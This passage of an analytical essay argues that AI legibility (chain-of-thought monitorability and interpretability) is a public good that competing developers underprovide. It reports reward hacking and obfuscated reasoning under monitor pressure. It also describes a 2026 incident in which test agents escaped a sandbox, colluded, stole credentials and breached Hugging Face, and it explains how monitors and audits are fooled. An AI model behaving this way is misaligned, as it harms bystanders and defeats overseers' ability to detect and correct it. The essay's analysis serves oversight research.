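# Machine legibility as a public good that competing firms underprovide

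## What is machine legibility, and in what sense is it a public good?

Machine legibility is the degree to which humans, with tools, can correctly read what an artificial intelligence (AI) system is computing and why. It needs study because nobody writes a modern AI system line by line. Developers design a process that trains a neural network, a very large web of adjustable numbers, and the network picks up its abilities during training. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers almost never understand the resulting mechanisms.

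Developers partly determine how opaque a model is, because they choose its architecture and what to reward in training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that one of the main ways of reading a model is fragile and that future development choices could easily destroy it. There is also an economic argument that legibility is a public good that competing companies will underprovide, because the company bears the cost while most of the benefit goes to other people. The term "public good" fits some parts of the subject much better than others.

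### Two ways to read a model

Developers train reasoning models, the current kind of language model, to write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Training mostly rewards the final answer, not the chain of thought, so the chain of thought can contain things that the answer would not, such as a plan to cheat. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads this text and flags anything suspicious. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), such monitoring can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs.

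*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons to expect the text a model writes to be related to its computation. The first is necessity. Nearly all leading systems are Transformers, which pass information up through a fixed stack of layers for each token. Information from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the token the model has just written. A long enough sequence of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text at some point, much as a person doing long division has to use the paper. The second reason is propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when the task does not force them to. Propensity is the weaker reason, since a model could lose the habit and still do the task.

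The word "correctly" in the definition of legibility matters because fluent text can mislead. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes several tests of this. In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic added hints to test questions. In cases where a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those figures may overstate the problem, since later work found that a hint can shape the written steps without the model citing it. In a newer test, a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, one OpenAI model checked records in which another had broken the rules. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not said how many records were compared or why the monitor got worse, so the result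 holds only for that set-up, and in other experiments reading the chain of thought helped.

The second way to read a model is to look at its activations, the internal numbers the network computes as it processes each token, instead of the text it writes. Interpretability is the research and tools that explain a model's behaviour from these numbers. Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches. In reverse engineering, researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does, and test the guess. In concept-based work, they start from a human idea and look for where the network represents it.

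Both are hard because the network doesn't divide into obvious parts. Single artificial neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. The methods a network learns can also be unfamiliar to us. Researchers who trained a small model to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) discovered only afterwards that it used a Fourier transform, a technique from the mathematics of waves. Korbak and colleagues judged in 2025 that reliable, practical tools for overseeing AI agents this way would need further research breakthroughs.

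### Why readability does not maintain itself

The chain of thought is readable today largely by luck. Models learn from human writing first, so they start out using words roughly as people do. Korbak and colleagues list several ways this readability could be lost. More reinforcement learning, which is training by reward for correct results, can let the text drift away from plain language because the reward doesn't depend on it. Training the text to look tidy or inoffensive may stop it from reflecting how the model decides. Even training only the final answers to please people can affect the reasoning, since the same weights generate both. And a new architecture can permit latent reasoning, which happens in the model's internal numbers without appearing as text.

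Much of the loss of legibility comes from ordinary work to improve models. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a paper from OpenAI, examines two warning signs: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and how far it can control what its chain of thought contains. Base models that predict text better, and models with certain architectural changes, could do more without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. The team acknowledges that both signs are imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale.

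Developers can restore some of a model's readability with an extra stage of training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) added a stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one through compression and another through training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three.

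Interpretability methods need upkeep as new models appear. Sharkey and colleagues list extending the methods to a broader range of models among the field's open problems, so a tool built for one architecture may need more work before it can be used on the next.

### Public goods, externalities and free-riding

Suppose Bob pays for a streetlight outside his house, and Sally, next door, also walks home by it. Her use of the light leaves no less of it for Bob, so the light is non-rival. Bob can't stop her using it, so it is also non-excludable. A good with both properties is a public good under the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, whether a government or a private person supplies it. A film in a cinema is also non-rival, because one more viewer takes nothing from the rest, but the owner can turn people away. Economists call this a club good.

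An externality is an effect on someone who took no part in the transaction. Sally's benefit is a positive externality, and factory smoke is a negative one. Every public good creates positive externalities, but not every positive externality comes from a public good. When a beekeeper's bees pollinate the orchard next door, the pollination is a positive externality whether or not anyone could restrict access to it or use it up.

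Free-riding means enjoying a benefit without helping to pay for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a radio station, and its numbers also work for the streetlight. Suppose the light costs 150 and is worth 100 to each of two neighbours, Bob and Sally. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 while Sally gains 100. Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by not paying. The same is true of Sally, so neither pays and they go without the light.

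If the light were worth 160 to Bob, he would buy it himself, and Sally's free ride would do no harm. So a good that also benefits other people may still be supplied if the buyer's own share of the benefit is large enough.

### Several goods under one name

People who call legibility a public good may have any of several things in mind, and these score differently on the two tests.

| The good | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can its supplier shut outsiders out? | Nearest type |
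|---|---|---|---|
| A readable model | Hardly | Yes | Club good |
| Published methods for reading models | No | No, once published | Public good |
| Access to a model's reasoning or design | Hardly | Yes | Club good |
| Published findings about a model | No | No, once published | Public good |
| Lower risk of harm from the model | No, where the risk is general | No | Public good, or a plain externality |

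When a company's model reasons in clear English, ten evaluators can read the reasoning as easily as one. But the company decides whether any of them sees it, and companies often withhold the raw text. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, accept that there are legitimate reasons to do so, since rivals could train their own models on the text and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Legibility is therefore a club good, and even if a model is perfectly legible, the company may be the only one able to read its reasoning. The essay *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* points out that the risk of hiding the text falls on the customers who rely on the model's output, and not necessarily on the developer.

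Legibility is not perfectly non-rival, since showing chains of thought to the public could make them slightly less informative for other readers. Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation on whether developers should do this, because publicity could create pressure to train the text to look safe, and that training could make it less truthful.

Interpretability methods fit the textbook definition of a public good most closely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the idea of a steam engine, which is a public good, from any particular engine, which is not. A technique for interpreting activations is an idea in this sense. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, expect advances in interpretability to spread through the field even where intellectual property restricts them for a time. They also note that some safety research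 makes systems more capable, which gives its owner a reason to keep it secret. Even when a method is published, outsiders cannot use it to interpret a company's model without access to that model.

Access is therefore a separate good. In a pilot assessment, developers gave the non-profit evaluator METR raw chains of thought under agreed terms, and Davies and Bearman want such access for qualified outsiders, including governments and accredited researchers. This kind of access is a club good, because only approved people receive it. A monitorability score in a safety report, however, is available to any reader once the report is published. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asks companies to publish enough about their architectures for outside scientists to judge whether a model could do complex reasoning that never appears in its chain of thought. Davies and Bearman audited OpenAI,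 Anthropic and Google DeepMind against five indicators of monitorability and found that none of the three reported all five, though each indicator was reported by at least one of them.

What the public gets from all this is mainly a lower chance of being harmed. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity had it been running, as Davies and Bearman relate. The firm that stood to gain most from that monitoring had no say in whether OpenAI switched it on. It would have received the protection free, as the orchard owner does the pollination. (The case also shows that a readable model protects nobody until somebody reads it.)

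A benefit of this sort, which goes to an identifiable bystander, is strictly called a "positive externality." "Public good" is the right term when the danger is general, because a lower chance of an accident that could strike anyone protects everybody at once. Blomquist and colleagues similarly distinguish safe and controllable AI, which is the core good, from the tools that produce it, which may be excludable or rival. When one company pays to keep its own model readable, its competitors free-ride by sharing in the lower risk without paying, but their own models don't become readable as a result.

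### The argument in premises

When a public letter called for a pause in AI research, the philosopher Juvshik described the research as a free-rider problem and warned that good intentions would not be enough. Blomquist and colleagues argue that companies cannot fully capture the benefits of AI safety in general, while its costs directly reduce their profits. The same argument can be applied to legibility.

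1. Most of the benefit of a readable model goes to people other than its developer.
2. Keeping the model readable costs the developer something real, whether in performance, computing power or money.
3. A developer that pays this cost loses ground to rivals that do not.
4. Developers that each decide alone will therefore supply less readability than would be best with everyone's benefit counted.

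The first premise has to be about the size of the private benefit relative to the cost. A developer also needs to know what its own systems are doing, and if that benefit exceeds the cost, the developer is like the Bob who values the light at 160. The second premise could be true and still not matter much if the cost is trivial. On the third, *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, warns that competitive pressure may drive developers to more efficient architectures with no human-readable chain of thought. Competition would have that effect only if buyers value the added efficiency more than the lost readability.

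By the streetlight test, a developer supplies "less than would be best" when it does not provide extra readability even though everyone affected, taken together, would give up more for it than it would take to provide. The argument does not imply that the most readable model is always the right one. Korbak and colleagues allow that a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a model that behaves dramatically better.

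## Who benefits when an AI system can be read, and how much does its developer keep?

The first premise of the argument concerns how much of the value of making a model readable goes to its developer and how much goes to everyone else. That value is small unless an overseer learns more from reading a model's chain of thought than from watching its actions, so the evidence on that comes first.

### How much reading helps

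OpenAI's 2025 study of monitorability made the comparison directly, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each evaluation, one AI model (the monitor) tried to predict something about the behaviour of another (the agent). In some, the researchers changed the agent's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question, and checked whether the monitor could tell why the answer had changed. In others, they chose tasks that could be solved in only a few ways, such as a maths problem that requires certain theorems. Experts listed the possible solutions, and the monitor had to work out which steps the agent had taken. In the rest, the monitor had to predict a property that the researchers could measure independently, such as whether a program cheated on its tests.

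OpenAI scores monitorability with G-mean². In its usual form, this is the share of cases with misbehavior that the monitor flags, multiplied by the share of cases without misbehavior that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors given only actions and final outputs. When OpenAI gave monitors of one model, o4-mini, more computing power, their predictions improved faster if they could read the chain of thought. Longer chains of thought were also easier to monitor, so a developer can gain some monitorability by using more computing power.

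The results were weak on sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, with very low monitorability on one test. OpenAI cautions that each evaluation checks a single aspect of a model's reasoning, and that models may increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The company was also largely assessing its own models, though it included three from other developers.

Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. For example, an action log is enough to show that an agent deleted a file without permission. But if the agent had permission, the log can't show whether it deleted the file to hide a mistake. If the chain of thought then gives a plausible excuse, the monitor has no evidence against it.

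Innocent-looking reasoning may make a monitor less effective even when an agent's actions reveal a lot. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, the monitor missed far more violations when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions, possibly because the agent's description of its own behavior misled it. A cautious overseer could run two monitors, show the reasoning to only one, and investigate whenever either raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms.

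### Developers, customers, rivals and the public

The developer benefits first and most often. Training rewards a model for reaching a result, and models find ways to reach it that nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident describes an agent asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it, and earned a reward, so training reinforced the cheating. OpenAI reviewed chains of thought, actions and outputs from millions of training and evaluation records, and found that cheating had become more common as some training runs went on. Developers have commercial reasons to look for this behavior, because a company that misses it ends up with inflated test scores and a model that may take similar shortcuts when working for paying customers.

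Customers benefit when they can see why a model is failing. A programmer whose model keeps getting one step wrong may discover from the chain of thought that it misread an instruction, and can reword the instruction instead of guessing. The developer recovers part of this benefit through sales. But customers are less protected if they can only ask a model to explain itself and can't see its reasoning. When OpenAI asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy," its monitors gained less from the answers than from the reasoning behind them.

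Rival firms benefit from whatever the developer publishes. When OpenAI reconstructed what its agents had done in the Hugging Face incident, it found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a tool for managing software packages, and reported them to its maker, JFrog. Any rival that runs Artifactory gets the fixes without paying for the investigation. Rivals also learned that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the test of hacking ability that the agents were taking. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed when they conspired to cheat. Anyone who uses the test now knows to check for impossible tasks before starting it.

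Outsiders such as Hugging Face gain a lower chance of harm, which the developer can't charge them for.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two models could exploit software flaws. One was the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI kept in-house. It ran them as agents in a sandbox that was supposed to cut them off from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another on Artifactory, a tool for storing software packages, and then used it to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. By OpenAI's account, they ran code on 41 production server processes, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private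 code repositories.

Hugging Face had no part in the test. KQED reports that the company noticed and stopped the break-in without OpenAI's help, and that OpenAI traced it to its own models only days later. By then, Hugging Face had gone to the local police, according to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), and had brought in the FBI, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions two other bystanders, a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of an unnamed service. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth points out that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

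Hugging Face stopped the attack without using the agents' chains of thought, since a victim can detect a break-in from activity on its own servers. Reading the chains of thought inside OpenAI could have helped earlier, and reading them later helped people understand why the agents had attacked.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on six days that two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research spent at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts that included raw chains of thought. They estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal solutions to their tasks, but the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, since many were already confident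 that their tasks had no solution. Hiding the solutions better would do little to stop an agent that is after the scorer. The agents' reasoning also showed that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group cheat, and because they tended to help their peers.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues handed most of the analysis to AI agents, which made mistakes. They used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. OpenAI invited them in and gave them unredacted transcripts, but allowed them to publish only thirty raw excerpts. They say that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

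OpenAI might have been able to protect Hugging Face by reading its agents' reasoning at the time. The company later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today reports that in the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had no such monitors running on these evaluations during the incident. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, adds that the replay was the company's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check of it.

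The replay result also calls for caution because OpenAI expanded the system in response to this incident, so the replay tested it on a case its designers already knew. In addition, the system begins with probes that look for suspicious patterns in a model's activations, before other models read its reasoning and tool use, so the result doesn't show how much the chain of thought contributed. A live case in September is better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

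An alert is only useful if somebody acts on it. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed agents reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised another alarm, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. Thirty hours' notice would probably have been enough under that rule, but it might not have been under the practices in place in June.

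OpenAI bore much of the harm itself. The agents also attacked its systems and read 956 stored credentials, such as passwords and keys, according to The Next Web. OpenAI had to rebuild the affected computing cluster, and it stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. After the escape in September, OpenAI again paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models, according to Diario TI.

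Weeks without training set back a company in a race, so a developer that expects such delays has a selfish reason to read its models. But OpenAI imposed the pauses on itself because it thought them prudent after a public embarrassment, and a less careful company might expect to skip them.

### How far the private benefit reaches

A sceptic can make a good case that developers don't need any help with legibility. Companies trained models to write chains of thought because the text makes them better at hard problems. As OpenAI explains, training in effect searches for the reasoning that is most useful in getting to a rewarded answer. The company would pay for that text even if no safety team ever read it, so legibility is a by-product. Users like to see the reasoning, engineers need it to find bugs, and incidents are damaging enough that developers have their own reasons to prevent them. OpenAI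 now monitors every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its flagship GPT-6 Astra. On this view, the developer is like the Bob who values the streetlight at 160 and buys it for himself, so his neighbours' free-riding does no harm.

Much of the sceptic's case is right, and it even covers some dangerous behaviour, because the early signs of a disaster can be everyday bugs. The cheating that OpenAI found in its training records made its models worse at their job, and it was also practice for what happened in July. If the company had caught and corrected it for purely commercial reasons, Hugging Face might have been spared at no extra cost.

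The case is weaker for a fault that leaves a model's ordinary performance intact until it does serious harm. No customer complains and no test score drops, so an engineer looking for bugs has no particular reason to search for it. Performance also gives developers a reason to keep models reasoning, but not necessarily to keep that reasoning readable.

The research model that drove the July attack had no customers, and the evaluations lacked protections that OpenAI's commercial products had. In a test after the incident, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Its earlier chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on the use of models for coding inside the company. The Decoder reports that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor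 by default. Buyers can demand safeguards on what they buy, but they have little influence over what happens in a laboratory. This is a single case, and error explains part of it, since OpenAI also left its own systems exposed.

The difficulty with very large harms is partly arithmetical. Let *c* be the yearly cost of some extra monitoring and *b* its everyday benefit to the developer. Let *p* be the amount by which it lowers the yearly chance of a disaster that would cost the developer *D* and everyone else *H*. The developer comes out ahead if

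*b* + *pD* > *c*,

while everyone taken together comes out ahead if

*b* + *p*(*D* + *H*) > *c*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the monitoring costs $500 million, brings the company $200 million in everyday benefits, and removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The company's owners can lose at most the $100 billion it is worth. The monitoring is then worth only $300 million to the company, so the company won't buy it, although it is worth $1.2 billion to everyone, including the company. If the worst possible accident did only $10 billion of damage, all of it to outsiders, the total benefit would be $210 million and the company would be right to refuse.

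The sceptic has a good answer for frequent, moderate failures, where *b* is large and the developer suffers much of the damage. For larger harms, *H* can keep growing after *D* has reached its limit, so the developer's own motives cover less and less of the risk. How much that matters depends on *p*, which nobody can measure well for events that have never happened. The first premise is therefore well supported for catastrophic harms, if one accepts that they are possible, and doubtful for everyday ones.

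### Explanations that reassure without being true

The sums above assume that what people read is accurate, but a false explanation can be worse than none. Suppose a hospital has a doctor check every recommendation from an AI system until an auditor approves the system's explanations of itself. The developer gets this approval and makes its sale whether or not the explanations are true. If they are true, the hospital saves the doctor's time at little risk, but if they are false, it drops a check that was catching errors, and its patients are worse off than they would have been with no explanations.

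*Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) warns that "explanation theater," a compelling account of a model that fails under scrutiny, could undermine audits and create false confidence in the model's safety. One of its examples is SHAP, a common method that scores how much each input contributed to a model's output. A developer can rig a model so that SHAP credits harmless inputs while the model actually decides by a sensitive attribute. The paper argues a position and doesn't measure how often auditors are fooled, but companies have a clear incentive to offer reassuring explanations, which help them sell, and may supply too few true ones.

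Honest readers can also give false assurance. During the Hugging Face investigation, an AI analyst working for Wijk and colleagues summarised an episode in which an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private code repository, but it did not make clear that this was malicious. A second AI analyst, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first might have made it sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. The human investigators saw no clear sign that either analyst was lying. They had found more generally that the model they used for analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

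An auditor can test some explanations by intervening in the model. If a developer claims that a component makes a decision, the auditor can alter the component's activations and see whether the decision changes as the explanation predicts. Sengupta and colleagues favour explanations tested this way over those that merely fit a model's outputs. They also acknowledge that the tools don't yet scale to the most capable models, and that several explanations may fit the same behaviour.

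## What does it cost a developer to keep a model readable?

The second premise of the argument is that a developer must give something up to keep a model readable. Researchers call this the monitorability tax, and it covers three sacrifices. A developer may refrain from training the chain of thought directly, even where that would improve the model. It may run a small model for a long time instead of a large model for a short time. Or it may do without latent reasoning, which could be far more efficient than writing the reasoning down. People expect only this third sacrifice to be very large, and it has the least evidence behind it.

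### Leaving the chain of thought alone

OpenAI wrote about the tax in March 2025, in Baker, Huizinga and colleagues' *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. The company was training a frontier model to fix code until it passed its tests, and the model found two ways to cheat that worked in nearly every task. It could exit the program before all the tests had run, or raise an error that made the tests skip themselves. A weaker model, GPT-4o, caught 95% of these cheats when it could read the chain of thought and 60% when it saw only actions and outputs. The monitor therefore need not be as expensive as the model it reads.

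A monitor that good could also be used in training, to penalise the model whenever its reasoning looks bad. The team tried this on a less advanced model. At first, the model became more capable without cheating any more than one trained in the ordinary way. With further training, it learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and went on cheating. To keep the model's reasoning readable, a cautious developer gives up the early improvement, because it can't easily tell when the improvement stops and the concealment begins.

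The developer can still use the monitor to find and repair flaws that let a model cheat. When Baker and colleagues' monitor found a cheat in the frontier model's training, the team repaired the flaw that allowed it, and the cheating rate dropped quickly. They warn that even such repairs might push a model slightly towards cheats the monitor can't see, though they found no evidence of this.

Some direct pressure may also be harmless. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* observes that reasoning becomes obfuscated in some experiments and stays legible in others, and offers a framework for predicting which rewards make it obfuscated. If these predictions prove reliable, developers will have to give up only those rewards.

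The Chinese company DeepSeek used a reward to make its R1 model's reasoning easier to read. The model tended to mix languages in its chain of thought, so DeepSeek rewarded it for the share of words in the intended language. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that this lowered performance slightly. This loss occurred in a real product, but the reward only made the language more consistent, and a chain of thought written entirely in English can still leave out what matters.

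Reinforcement learning that doesn't reward or penalize the model's reasoning text seems compatible with readability so far. OpenAI checked two of its frontier training runs in 2025 and found that monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. There may still be a trade-off. According to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), training a model with longer contexts can hold back gains in monitorability even when it improves performance.

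### A smaller model that thinks for longer

OpenAI's 2025 study uses "monitorability tax" differently, to mean the extra computing power needed to get the same work out of a more readable model. A larger network does more computation for each token it writes, so more of its thinking can happen in its activations. A smaller network has to write more to reach the same answer, so a monitor has more to read.

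OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute spanned a hundredfold range, then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks. It ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared how easy the models were to monitor when they scored equally on standard tests. A small model at high effort could score as well as a large one at low effort and be easier to monitor, but it used more compute.

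The cost of running a model is roughly proportional to its size times the number of tokens it writes. Suppose a large model solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, and a model half its size needs 3,000. The small model then costs one and a half times as much to run, and the extra half is the tax. For the same money, the large model could have written 1,500 tokens, which might have made it a little better than the small one. The tax can therefore also be measured as the capability lost at equal spending, which OpenAI describes as small compared with the gain in monitorability.

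The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was well off the trend. The tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off may differ on unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI also left out waiting time, which matters to a customer waiting for a response.

### Why latent reasoning might be cheaper

When a model reasons in words, information from its late layers can return to its early ones only through the written token. Each layer passes a long list of numbers, the internal vector, up to the next. At the top, the model turns this vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. The model also stores results from earlier passes, but a layer can use only those computed at its own level or below. The lower layers therefore get no information about the runner-up tokens, or how close they came to being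 picked, unless the chosen token conveys it.

With latent reasoning, the model feeds the vector straight back to the early layers instead of converting it to a token. Each step can then carry more information, so the model may need fewer steps. It doesn't have to use steps on grammar, and it could keep several half-formed ideas going at once instead of committing to one word.

People usually show the possible gain from latent reasoning (also called "neuralese") by counting bits. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits. *An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* points out that this is about the size of a single number inside the network, while the internal vector contains thousands of them. A vector of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each has room for 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as the token. *13 Arguments About a Transition to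 Neuralese AIs* traces the comparison to *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop.

The actual gain is likely to be far smaller than 4,000-fold, because that figure measures how much a vector can hold, not how much of that capacity the model uses. Many of the vector's numbers overlap in what they represent, and their last few digits may have no effect. A chain of thought also has thousands of tokens, all of which the model can reread, so no single token has to hold all the reasoning.

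Words also have an advantage that the bit count doesn't measure. *The case against continuous chain of thought neuralese* argues that choosing from a fixed vocabulary removes small errors and makes large ones easier to identify and correct. In a vector, small errors remain and can grow as the model passes them along, much as flaws build up when a photocopy is photocopied again.

Models that reason in latent vectors are also harder to train. In ordinary pretraining, a network can process all the words of a text at once because they are known in advance. A latent vector isn't known until the model has computed it, so later steps have to wait for earlier ones, and parallel hardware sits partly idle.

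Small experiments suggest a more modest gain. In a method called Coconut, a model feeds its final vector back in as the next input. *Reflections on Neuralese* describes a test of this method on GPT-2 small, a tiny, old model, which performed about as well with between a tenth and a third of the usual number of reasoning tokens. The essay adds that it is hard to tell how this compares with what is theoretically possible. *Why Limit the Residual Stream to Layers and Not Tokens?* (2026) found that the original Coconut progressively loses its intermediate results, as each new vector overwrites information from earlier ones. The loss is worst on questions that require several linked steps, where a chain of thought is most useful.

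### Reusing layers

Recurrent depth is a milder form of latent reasoning that a leading product, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, already uses. The model still writes a chain of thought, but it can pass information through the same layers more than once before producing the next token. This is appealing because, as the Poggio Lab at MIT explains, a standard Transformer applies the same number of layers to "what's 2+2" as to a large maze. Adding layers increases the computation for both, whereas a model that reuses its layers could repeat them only when the problem is hard.

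A model with 100 layers looped twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, according to Understanding AI. The looped model does about as much computation but has half as many layers to store, so it needs less memory and costs less to deploy. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* tested looping with Huginn, a model of 3.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Huginn got better with more loops, especially at maths and coding, but the extra loops produced no additional text for a monitor to read.

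Whether looping saves money overall depends on which resource the developer is short of. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that looping a model *N* times during training multiplies the training computation by about *N*. Huginn used 32 loops, so the paper argues that the fair comparison is with an ordinary model of 112 billion parameters, not one of 3.5 billion.

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, put a number on the exchange. They trained 116 models with between one and eight passes through a repeated block of layers, keeping the total depth the same. They then estimated each model's effective size as

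*A* + *r*^0.46 × *B*,

where *A* is the number of parameters used once, *B* the number in the repeated block, and *r* the number of passes. If a repeated layer were as good as a new one, the exponent would be 1, and if repetition added nothing, it would be 0. With four passes, the block costs four times as much to run but counts as only 1.9 times its size. In their example, a looped model of 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one of 580 million and costs as much to train as one of a billion.

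By that measure, a developer that avoids recurrent depth saves computing power and incurs no penalty. But Schwethelm and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and they note that in earlier comparisons at equal compute, looped models did worse than ordinary models on factual knowledge but matched or overtook them on reasoning. They also found that changing how information passes between loops raises the exponent to 0.65, so better designs may make looped models more competitive.

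Gao and colleagues compared their model, Loopie, with an ordinary 48-layer model. Loopie has 27 somewhat wider layers and runs each one twice. Together, these layers do about 1.4 times as much computation per token as the ordinary model's. But because there are fewer layers to keep in memory during training, the hardware can process larger batches, and each training step takes about the same time. The team reports that Loopie performs substantially better than the ordinary model for the same training time. Looping could therefore be worthwhile for a company that budgets training by machine hours, even if it would not be for one that budgets by operations.

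The savings in stored parameters are larger. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) says that looped models usually do worse than ordinary ones of the same depth, but reports competitive results from an improved design with half the parameters. *Looped World Models* (2026) cites a two- to threefold gain in parameter efficiency for Ouro, a family of looped models.

Besides its parameters, a looped model has to store intermediate results from earlier tokens, and each loop normally stores its own set. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Shared Memory in Looped Transformers* (2026), later loops read the first loop's results and kept only a short window of their own. With five loops, one version that also used a different attention design predicted text better than a standard Transformer of the same size while using 76–79% less memory for context. The largest models in the study had a billion parameters,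 far fewer than a frontier model is likely to have.

In these experiments, giving up recurrent depth carried anywhere from no penalty to a moderate one, mostly in higher memory use. The results can't establish how much recurrent depth would help a frontier model, and they are even weaker evidence about a system that replaces its written reasoning entirely with vectors.

### A guess of tenfold

IAPS warns that competition may favour more efficient designs without readable reasoning. The figure people quote for the efficiency gain comes from an informal poll, in which IAPS researchers asked a miscellaneous group of people who do technical work on AI safety how large it might be. The median answer was that latent reasoning would be ten times as efficient at the time of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but the answers varied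 hugely.

This is very weak evidence. The respondents weren't a representative sample, and they were guessing about systems that nobody has built, at an unknown future date. People who work on safety may also have thought more about the dangers of latent reasoning than about the engineering that makes it difficult. The IAPS researchers themselves say nobody can know the size of the tax until models without a readable chain of thought outperform the best models that have one.

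The poll is still somewhat useful because it shows why the uncertainty matters. One of the researchers guessed that companies would find it very hard to avoid latent reasoning if it were more than about three times as efficient. Ten times is well above that, but the answers varied so widely that the true figure could easily be below three. The GPT-2 result falls in a similar range, though it counts reasoning steps in a tiny model, not the full cost of training and running a large one.

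### Training a model to be readable

Developers may be able to reduce the tax by training for monitorability directly, and here there are some measured costs. To reward informative reasoning, Bakker and Anwar have the model answer the same question several times, with a different chain of thought each time. For each answer, the method compares how likely the model was to give it after its own chain of thought with how likely it was, on average, after all of them. The reward is

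ln(*p*own ÷ *p*average),

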